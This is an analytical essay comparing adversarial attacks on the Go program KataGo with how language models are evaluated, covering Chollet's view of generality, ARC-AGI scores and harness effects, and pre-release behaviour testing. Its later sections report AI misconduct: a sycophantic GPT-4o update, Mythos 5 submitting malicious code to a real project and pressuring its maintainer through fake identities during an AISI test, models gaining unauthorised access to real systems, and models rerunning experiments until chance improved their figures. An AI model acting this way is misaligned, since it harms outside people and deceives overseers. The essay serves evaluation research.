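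Chollet argues that someone who plays chess very well must have general abilities, because nobody is born knowing chess and people use those abilities to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine that reached that level by another route. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess demands of people, including planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a chess champion program would need them too, but Deep Blue won without them. According to Chollet, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and little of that knowledge applied beyond similar board games.

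Developers can "buy" skill at a known task, Chollet argues, either with built-in knowledge or with training data. To show how data can do it, he describes a hashtable, a store of situations $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each paired with a good action $a_i$. When a new situation $s$ comes up, the table finds the most similar stored one and copies its action:

$$\pi(s) = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i d(s, s_i),$$

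where $d$ measures how different two situations are.

The table generalizes a little, because a stored action may also work in situations within a small distance $r$ of the original one. Adding entries fills the gaps and raises the table's skill, but $r$ stays the same. If three numbers were enough to describe every situation in a game, and ten values of each were close enough together, 1,000 entries would cover the whole game. With 20 numbers, the table would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries. Chollet concludes that even this crude system could master any video game, given unlimited data, and that researchers would learn nothing from its success about how to achieve generality.

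In 2019 he thought deep-learning systems were conceptually similar to such a table, though he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalize more strongly. KataGo is more than a table. Its 56.6 million training games, at about 200 moves each, contain some 11 billion positions, out of about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal ones. Most middle-game positions it faces were not in those games, yet it plays them extremely well.

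Wu's explanation of the ring error also points to a faulty rule and not to a missing entry. In the forum thread, one comment sets out two ways to count a group's liberties:

- Collect all the empty points next to the group and count each of them once.
- Let each stone add its own liberties to the totals that its neighbours pass along, with a correction for points that touch the group more than once.

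The second method needs less memory because it doesn't track which stones it has already counted. Both methods give the right answer on a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. On a closed ring with 8 liberties, the second method returns to its starting point and keeps counting, reaching 16 after two laps and 24 after three. Programmers often make the same mistake when they forget to mark visited points.

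Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening, and that rings were too rare in training to make the more complicated method worth learning. FAR AI's transformer also later lost to rings, so the type of network probably doesn't fully explain the weakness.

If this is roughly right, the ring better illustrates another of Chollet's warnings, that when developers settle on one measure of success, the process of meeting it will take any shortcut available. Here the shortcut would be a method of counting that works in more than 99.9% of games.

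The repair experiments test Chollet's claim that more data about a task can raise skill without widening generalization. KataGo learned to beat each ring it practised against and then lost to a new variant, much as he would predict. The chess experiment by Zahavy and colleagues counts against a strong form of the claim, because AlphaZero practised on a varied sample of puzzle positions and then solved 88% of the rest. Sufficiently varied data can evidently widen what a system handles, at least within one collection of puzzles.

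Others drew similar conclusions from the Go result. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the attack paper, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, quotes this remark. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo really understood Go, and how it would handle strange styles of play outside its training. He took Pelrine's win as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will generalize to new circumstances.

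Russell's remark fits Chollet's argument well, if the haste was in inferring intelligence from a win rate. Marcus's conclusion that nobody can be sure is correct but weak, since it applies to human experts too. His suspicion about strange styles is also too broad. After the researchers blocked early passing, their first adversary still played very strangely, and it lost all 1,000 of its games. KataGo copes with most odd play but fails on one kind of structure.

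### Would a frozen human do any better?

Some defenders of the programs reply that a person would do just as badly against the same kind of attack. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times while training an adversary. If the attacker then won with what the adversary had found, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether the attacker had really beaten Carlsen. In the interview with Lantz, Morse similarly regards KataGo as simply a very good Go player, and says that anyone who looked for Shin's mistakes would find some too.

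A copy of a human player that was reset to exactly the same state before each game would certainly be exploitable, because it would answer the same moves in the same way. An attacker would need to find only one winning game, perhaps with the help of a strong engine, and could then replay it every time. The existence of an exploit therefore isn't enough to distinguish programs from people.

Human records can't rule out worse flaws either, because nobody has attacked a person so thoroughly. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, which would take someone playing Shin five times a day almost 550 years.

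The ring attack, however, works without repeating specific sequences of moves. A member of the research team wrote in the thread that, to their knowledge, it was the first such exploit to win consistently against top programs using substantial search. Players far weaker than the program can also use it. The post's author did not expect Carlsen to have a flaw of that kind. The author thought an adversary trained against Carlsen would find weaknesses, but that if they formed any pattern a person could understand, only another top grandmaster could use it.

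This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment. One reason to believe it is that Go players have looked for one another's weaknesses for centuries, and a simple flaw shared by most strong players would have given whoever found it a big advantage. But the people looking would have had the flaw too, so they may have missed it for the same reason that self-play does.

Once frozen, Carlsen would also keep all his skill but could no longer learn from one game to the next. That matters because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The thought experiment is a fair way to compare the skill of two fixed players, but it does not show that KataGo is as general as a person, because it makes them equal by removing much of what makes the person general. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes programs that keep learning while opponents attack them, which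 would close some of the gap by letting the program learn too.

### Average skill, the worst case and generality

Another defence is that a rare weakness leaves average skill intact, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose a program scores 98% against the world's best player, then starts losing every game in which a ring appears. If rings appear in one game in a thousand, the program's score falls to about 97.9%. Its Elo lead shrinks from 676 points to 667, a change too small for most rating lists to detect reliably.

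However, an average depends on the opponents as well as the program. Once Go players knew about the ring, some of them started building it on purpose, so the same version of KataGo could have a lower average on a public server. For someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, the old average is still the right measure. Chollet likewise considers performance on a task a perfectly good measure when that task is all the developer wants the system to do.

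A system can also be robust without being general, or the reverse. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game never loses, and the poker program Cepheus is nearly unbeatable at limit hold'em, but neither can do anything else. People are general but quite easy to beat. Chollet would not call KataGo general even if nobody had ever found a weakness in it.

An exploit can still be evidence about generality. KataGo failed against the ring, which neither its training nor its developers had prepared it for. But attackers search for failures, so one exploit doesn't show how well a system performs overall.

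To estimate that mark, a tester would have to choose unfamiliar situations without knowing which ones defeat the program. DeepMind came fairly close to this with the 17 strategies it kept out of AlphaStar's training, but the developers knew those strategies, which were new only to the program.

### People learn the trap, but KataGo learned its variants

KataGo's failure to learn a reliable defence against the ring attack is better evidence about generality than the discovery of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that people can understand the attack, carry it out, and easily tell a novice how to defend against it. KataGo practised against many examples of the attack and still lost to variants that a person would find no harder than the original.

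The comparison is not quite fair, because the novice gets a rule in words, while KataGo got only positions and the results of games. A fairer experiment would show beginners a series of lost games without comment, and nobody seems to have tried it. Pelrine is the closest to a test case, since he worked out the plan from the adversary's games and could use it against another program. But he was already a strong amateur who knew how to count liberties, and he was learning to attack, not to defend.

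In early 2023, forum readers already disagreed about what repairs would achieve. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might nearly have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary would always find another.

One commenter predicted that the network and the adversary would cycle forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network would learn to avoid rings in the top left corner, the adversary would switch to the top right, and the network would then learn to avoid rings there and forget what it had learned about the top left.

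The nine rounds of attack and defence came close to testing this. New ring attacks kept working, as the commenter expected, but KataGo did not forget how to counter the old ones, so it seems to have been accumulating special cases. Wu had seen signs of this two months into his own repair. KataGo evaluated many ring positions dramatically better by then, but there were many distinct tactical cases, and some were harder for it to learn than others.

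This is the best available evidence of a real lack of generality, and the earlier defences don't apply to it. KataGo kept training during the repairs, so unlike the frozen human, it had a chance to learn. Rings were also no longer rare in its training. Still, the failure concerns one concept in one game, and KataGo has clearly learned many other Go concepts well enough for professionals to learn from it.

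### Is any Go program "superhuman"?

The forum post originally used the words "solved" and "unsolved". Readers objected that a solved game is one for which someone has worked out perfect play, so the author renamed it and claimed instead that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. That moved the argument to another word with several meanings:

| What "superhuman" could mean | Does it fit KataGo? |
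|---|---|
| It beats the best humans when they play as they would against each other | Yes |
| It beats every human, whatever that person has prepared | Not in 2023, and unclear for the newest versions |
| It never loses through a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid | Not in any version that researchers have attacked in this way |

The people closest to the work now use wording that separates average performance from worst-case performance. Gleave told Nature that his team had started saying "typically superhuman", according to *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Scientific American's reprint of the article. Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

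Critics of the post also questioned whether a human had really won. One argued that the credit belonged largely to the adversary, which had used a substantial fraction as much computing power as KataGo. The author replied that players have always prepared with whatever help they could get, and that a match's score does not depend on where a player's knowledge came from.

The author has the stronger argument, because hardly any modern result would stand if outside help cancelled a win. IBM hired a grandmaster to help prepare Deep Blue, and few people credit him with beating Kasparov. Shin won a game against KataGo partly by memorising KataGo's own answers to a difficult opening. But a fair win by a prepared human refutes only the second and third meanings in the table.

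Estimates of how close KataGo is to perfect play also depend on the opponent. Morse believes it is within one full stone of perfection, or about 14 points, because the best programs can barely beat one another. He means a perfect player who does not know what KataGo gets wrong. The ring adversary does, in effect, have that knowledge, so its eight wins in FAR AI's sample games, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, do not contradict his estimate.

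The press had the same difficulty with Shin's match in July 2026. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, is wrong if only the score counts, because Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games three years earlier. It is right only if wins by exploit are excluded but a two-stone head start is allowed.

Even with that start, professionals lose about 90% of their games against the Chinese program FineArt, according to Morse. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the match, says most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose and would have considered a single win a success. KataGo also seems to have played with some features turned down, including a mode designed for handicap games, and Morse expects the sponsors to make it stronger next year. So by the first meaning in the table, the best human player still needs a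 head start.

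## Language models: testing ability on tasks nobody prepared for

Unlike a game program, a frontier language model (one of the strongest systems trained mainly on text) can do many different things. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, as Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. It also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only the images on the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). So a poor result on one of the tests below doesn't mean these models are incompetent in general.

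Developers mostly report language models' abilities as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark usually has far more tasks than a showmatch has games, so luck matters less. But the score only describes how a model does on tasks like the ones somebody chose. Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to show how the model would do on different ones, just as more ordinary games of Go would have done little to reveal the ring attack.

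Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of the models led the group's index of model capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Games written for the test

One way to find tasks that models have not practised is to make new ones. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, did this with a benchmark called gg-bench:

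1. OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules of 1,000 two-player games and a program to run each one.
2. For the games that worked, the researchers trained an agent by self-play for a million steps and saved four copies along the way.
3. They played the copies against one another, and kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing copy became the opponent, so the researchers knew that something could beat it. This left 126 games.
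4. A language model read the rules, the current position and the legal moves, then chose a move. It played each game 30 times.

In one of the games, players take turns claiming a square in a row of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. A player who spots this strategy needs no practice, so the game is a reasonable test of handling something new. It isn't entirely new, though, since mathematicians have long studied essentially the same game.

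Models that answered directly won between 7% and 10% of their games, and models that reasoned first won between 31% and 36%. o1, which wrote the games, had the best score but still lost most of them.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also depend on which games were selected. Combat games made up 31% of the original rulebooks but only 9% of the final set, probably because their rules were harder to program, while the share of number games rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers compared each pair of copies over only six games. If two copies were equally good and never drew, one or the other would still win at least five games about 22% of the time, so some of the opponents may have been stronger than the method intended. Self-play agents can also have exploitable weaknesses, so a language model could beat one without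 playing well.

The main advantage of gg-bench is that researchers can generate new games when models have trained on the old ones.

In a less formal example, OpenAI's post cites a run in which a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is a single, selected success in a sequel, and the training data may well have covered the original game, but it shows that a current model can succeed at a newly released game.

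### ARC-AGI and its replacements

ARC-AGI, which François Chollet devised, tests whether a system can solve puzzles unlike those it has seen. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, announced the third version on 25 March 2026. It consists of small turn-based video games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and even what the goal is.

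The ARC Prize Foundation tested these games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it loses points for trying things at random. The foundation also keeps some games hidden so that models cannot memorise them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The results page of ARC Prize shows how quickly that changed:

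| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best score rose from under 10% to almost 100% in less than two months, partly because the foundation changed how it ran the test. The next section explains that change.

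Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small got the same score on the first version and nearly the same on the second, but on the third version, one scored 72% and the other under 3%. The first two versions had made them look about equally good at new puzzles.

Some evidence suggests that models had, in effect, been prepared for the older versions. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. It believes that this helps models with the first two versions, though it doesn't know how much, or whether developers intended it.

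Very small networks are further evidence that a good score on a known format does not require broad ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Another network, with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Neither can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model. Specialised entries also caught up on ARC-AGI-2, where the winning score in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal.

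The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more impressive, because the games used for scoring were hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. At its highest reasoning setting, with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here.

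Still, OpenAI knew the format and could study 25 public games. The hidden games were new to the model, but its developers could have prepared it for games of that kind, so success on them doesn't show generality in the stricter sense. It's unclear whether OpenAI did prepare for them. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence, since the games are small and predictable and have definite goals. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

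### Abilities that testers had missed

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI's researchers, who looked at how the model had played. Part of the problem was the harness, the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves.

ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI ran the test with two settings it uses in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it.

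On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Nobody had retrained the model, so it was already capable of the higher score.

OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, and the public games are not used for official scores. But ARC Prize later found a large effect on its hidden games too, where GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning. The rise from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, both with the standard harness, is therefore a fairer measure of progress.

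The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% when each model uses its own provider's harness, but Faisal reports that it scores 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. The foundation now reports both scores. It keeps the standard harness to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future general system should be able to manage with it.

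Outsiders have also got better results from released models. In 2025 the developer Poetiq wrote a program that had Gemini 3 Pro improve its answers over repeated rounds. ARC Prize verified that this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, although the cost rose from 81 cents to $31 a task. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.5.

A low score therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, just as a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, because both results depend on how much effort went into getting them.

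Game programs seldom surprise people in this way. They have one goal, and their developers already look for the settings that win most often. The closest equivalent is how much KataGo searches, a setting its users know about. People use language models for so many purposes that no developer can try every task with every setup before release.

### Checking answers against each other

As models become stronger, fewer people can tell whether their answers are right. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues proposed testing instead whether a system's answers are consistent. They tried four checks on the chess engines Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Beyond Accuracy*:

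- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Rotations and reflections.** Turning or mirroring the board should change nothing, provided there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- **Swapped sides.** Exchanging the two sides' positions should reverse the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should hardly change after the engine's own preferred move.

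Both engines failed all four checks in some positions.

The third check shows how much an inconsistency can prove. Let $E(P)$ be an engine's evaluation of position $P$ from White's point of view, and let $P'$ be the position with the sides swapped. If the correct value of $P$ is $v$, that of $P'$ is $-v$. The gap between the engine's two answers is

$$\Delta = |E(P) + E(P')| \le |E(P) - v| + |E(P') + v|.$$

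The two terms on the right are the engine's errors, so at least one of them must be $\Delta/2$ or more. If an engine puts White three pawns ahead in one position and only one pawn behind in the swapped version, the tester knows that one of the evaluations is wrong by at least a pawn, without needing to know which.

Fluri and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. For example, the world record for a race can only get faster, but GPT-4 forecast sports records that got both better and worse over time.

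Hu and colleagues also describe later findings about Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies for every relation they tested, on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these with the original shallow search, but the engine was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. Search corrected these inconsistencies far better than it corrected KataGo's error about rings.

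A system can pass such consistency checks and still be wrong. If it overrates every ring by the same amount, rotating the board or swapping the colours won't reveal the error. Wang and colleagues in effect ran a consistency check that KataGo failed when they compared pairs of Go positions in which a stone or two opened or closed a ring. But they knew which stones to change because they had already found the attack.

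Hu and colleagues applied several of these checks to six language models in late 2025. For each kind of change, they gave each model 500 pairs of positions in the usual notation for chess programs. They counted a pair as consistent if the model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other.

Rotating the board by 180 degrees, which for a person is like walking round to the other side of the table, disrupted the models most. Only 1.6% to 10.6% of pairs were consistent, depending on the model. Mirroring the board from left to right was much less disruptive, with about three quarters of pairs consistent for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek Chat. When the researchers described the same position in words, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs.

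The models seem to have misread many of the rotated positions. They declined to evaluate the position in 1,367 of the 3,000 answers, compared with 355 before the rotation. In 1,324 of those 1,367 cases, the answer described the position as illegal or impossible. The claim that one side had more than one king appeared in 818 answers, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, White's king was on one of the two rows farthest from its starting row, which is rare in ordinary games.

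Averages alone could have hidden most of this. DeepSeek Chat's average gap after rotation came from only 32 pairs, because for the rest it either declined to answer or gave a score that meant checkmate. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap partly because it gave ordinary scores for far more pairs (366), and in 352 of those the two scores differed by more than three pawns.

These results have clear limits. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned and was no more than 10% consistent on rotated boards, but it often reached a length limit before giving an answer. The researchers asked each question once, so some differences may be ordinary variation between answers. They also made the rotated positions by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so the positions were strange even before rotation. The models are now about a year old,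 and stronger ones may read the notation correctly. The experiment still shows that a model can do fairly well on normal positions and fail on equivalent but uncommon ones.

### Models against models

In August 2025, the competition site Kaggle ran the first chess tournament for language models on its Game Arena, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. By the calculation for records without a loss, four games are compatible with a loss rate as high as 53%.

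Longer contests would reduce that uncertainty, and unlike a fixed benchmark they have no top score, because the opponents improve as well. But like matches between chess engines, they can miss exploits, because language models learn from much the same text and may share blind spots, and none of the players has trained to beat one particular opponent. To look for exploits, organisers would need to let someone train an adversary against a fixed model, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

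### Rediscovering a method the models had not seen

Tasks that are new to both a language model and its developers are hard to find, because the training data covers so much. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that comes close. The group took a recent paper by human researchers that two models could not have seen, and tested whether the models could produce something as good.

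The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not receive the paper. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing training method, with instructions to invent a better one. They had no internet access. Epoch AI then compared each model's improvement with the improvement from SDPO:

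$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline score}}.$$

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared over similar training times and credited only with the legitimate part of the improvement. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better figures, and the researchers excluded those gains.

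Before Epoch AI finished writing up the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it had been given for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to use SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

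Because of that prior knowledge, the score no longer measures invention. Sol had to think of a method, build it and test it, while Astra could start from a method it remembered. Astra may have scored higher because it was more inventive, because it was a better engineer, or just because it had a later training cut-off. The result still suggests that carrying out a known idea was also difficult for these models. But the original test can't be repeated on them, just as a tester couldn't measure whether Shin Jin-seo could find the right replies to an opening he had already memorised.

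The test also covers only one invention, chosen after people had already made it work. The models were therefore compared with a human success and not with the many human attempts that failed. Two models falling short once is about as small a sample as a showmatch, and they might have done better with a different harness. The result is good evidence that these two models could not easily do this piece of research in late 2026, but weaker evidence about how often they would fail at other research.

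Testing models on unpublished work avoids the problem of memorized answers, at least for a while. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two such case studies. In each, researchers gave agents the main question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's own authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. A test like this needs new papers and willing experts every time, so it is much more expensive than rerunning a benchmark.

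New tests are also needed increasingly often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### How far the comparison with games goes

Developers of game-playing AIs and language models can train for a target once they know what it is. A high score is therefore most informative when the test is new, before models have had time to learn from it.

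Failures are harder to compare between game-playing AIs and language models. KataGo's error about rings was a failure at the only thing it does, and every opponent could use it to win. A language model is trained on so many subjects that weakness in one is little evidence of weakness in others. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish. Chollet argued that skill at chess doesn't prove a machine has general ability. By the same reasoning, a poor score on one kind of puzzle doesn't prove that a machine lacks it, especially when a change of settings can triple the score.

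Nobody can explain the ring attack to KataGo, so its developers have to train it on example positions. Users can give a language model advice in words, for example by telling it that a chess position has only one white king and asking it to look again. Hu and colleagues suggest prompts that take account of the board's symmetry as one possible remedy. Such advice won't always work, but it takes very little effort to try.

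Models can also correct themselves from experience during a task. In one maze game from ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. It first wrote one to find routes, then added rules for combat and for moving guards, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

But these corrections normally last only as long as the conversation or the notes the model keeps. Unless the developer has retrained the model or changed its instructions, the weakness remains, and the model can repeat a mistake it has already corrected when someone asks the same question in a new conversation.

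## Language models: what testing of behaviour before release has missed

Before releasing a language model, developers also test how it behaves, for example whether it deceives people or ignores limits it has been given. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably acts as intended. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers alignment harder to test than ability, because testers must find out whether a model *will* misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it could.

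### Who tests a model, and which version

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic tested how far the model could help someone make a weapon, speed up AI research or carry out cyberattacks, and how it handled requests involving bias or users' wellbeing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, also lists sections on the safety of agents and on influence campaigns.

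METR (2026) describes the terms on which METR tested version 5.2 from outside. METR worked unpaid and assessed only abilities relevant to AI research. It could query the model through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and provided a researcher to interview. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November, and concern an early snapshot of the model. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

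METR tested Anthropic's model before release, so its findings apply to the released model only if Anthropic changed little between the test and the release. Testers of a finished chess engine don't face this uncertainty, because they play the same version the public will get.

Outsiders do not test every release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined how four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, behaved as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

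Some checks are also short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Long tasks with network access were hard to test in that time, and the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring its own staff's use of the model.

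### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what the company had checked beforehand:

- **Offline tests.** These fixed sets of prompts covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
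- **Safety tests.** The ones that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.
- **A user trial.** OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

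OpenAI chose to rely on good figures despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also started using as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial for the same reason it was sycophantic. KataGo's estimates of its own position were a poor check on the ring for a similar reason.

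Unlike the ring, this failure was not rare. Trial users could encounter it in ordinary conversations, so a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same result, only more precisely.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

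The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the figures look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. It published these plans on 2 May, before anyone could know whether they would work.

### An attack during a test

The most serious documented case happened during a routine test of hacking ability. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, seven models made 122 attempts in an AISI test to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these attempts, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

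In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

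The test came after the model's release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced both versions on 9 June, more than six weeks earlier. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. But AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and deliberately allowed internet access, a configuration that nobody could buy.

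So the incident shows that pre-release tests gave too favourable a picture of the underlying model, but not that customers were encountering this behaviour. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*, a set of third-party notes, records that at launch Anthropic rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

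The 21% is also not an estimate for ordinary work, because the test made unsanctioned actions more likely. The challenge was hard, and nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also forbade the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden solution in 7 of 10 such runs. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

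Some failures were in the records of earlier tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not.

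That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In the January case, the test had brought out the behaviour about seven months before anyone identified it. Running more tests would not have helped unless a person or program also checked the results.

### Replaying the incident

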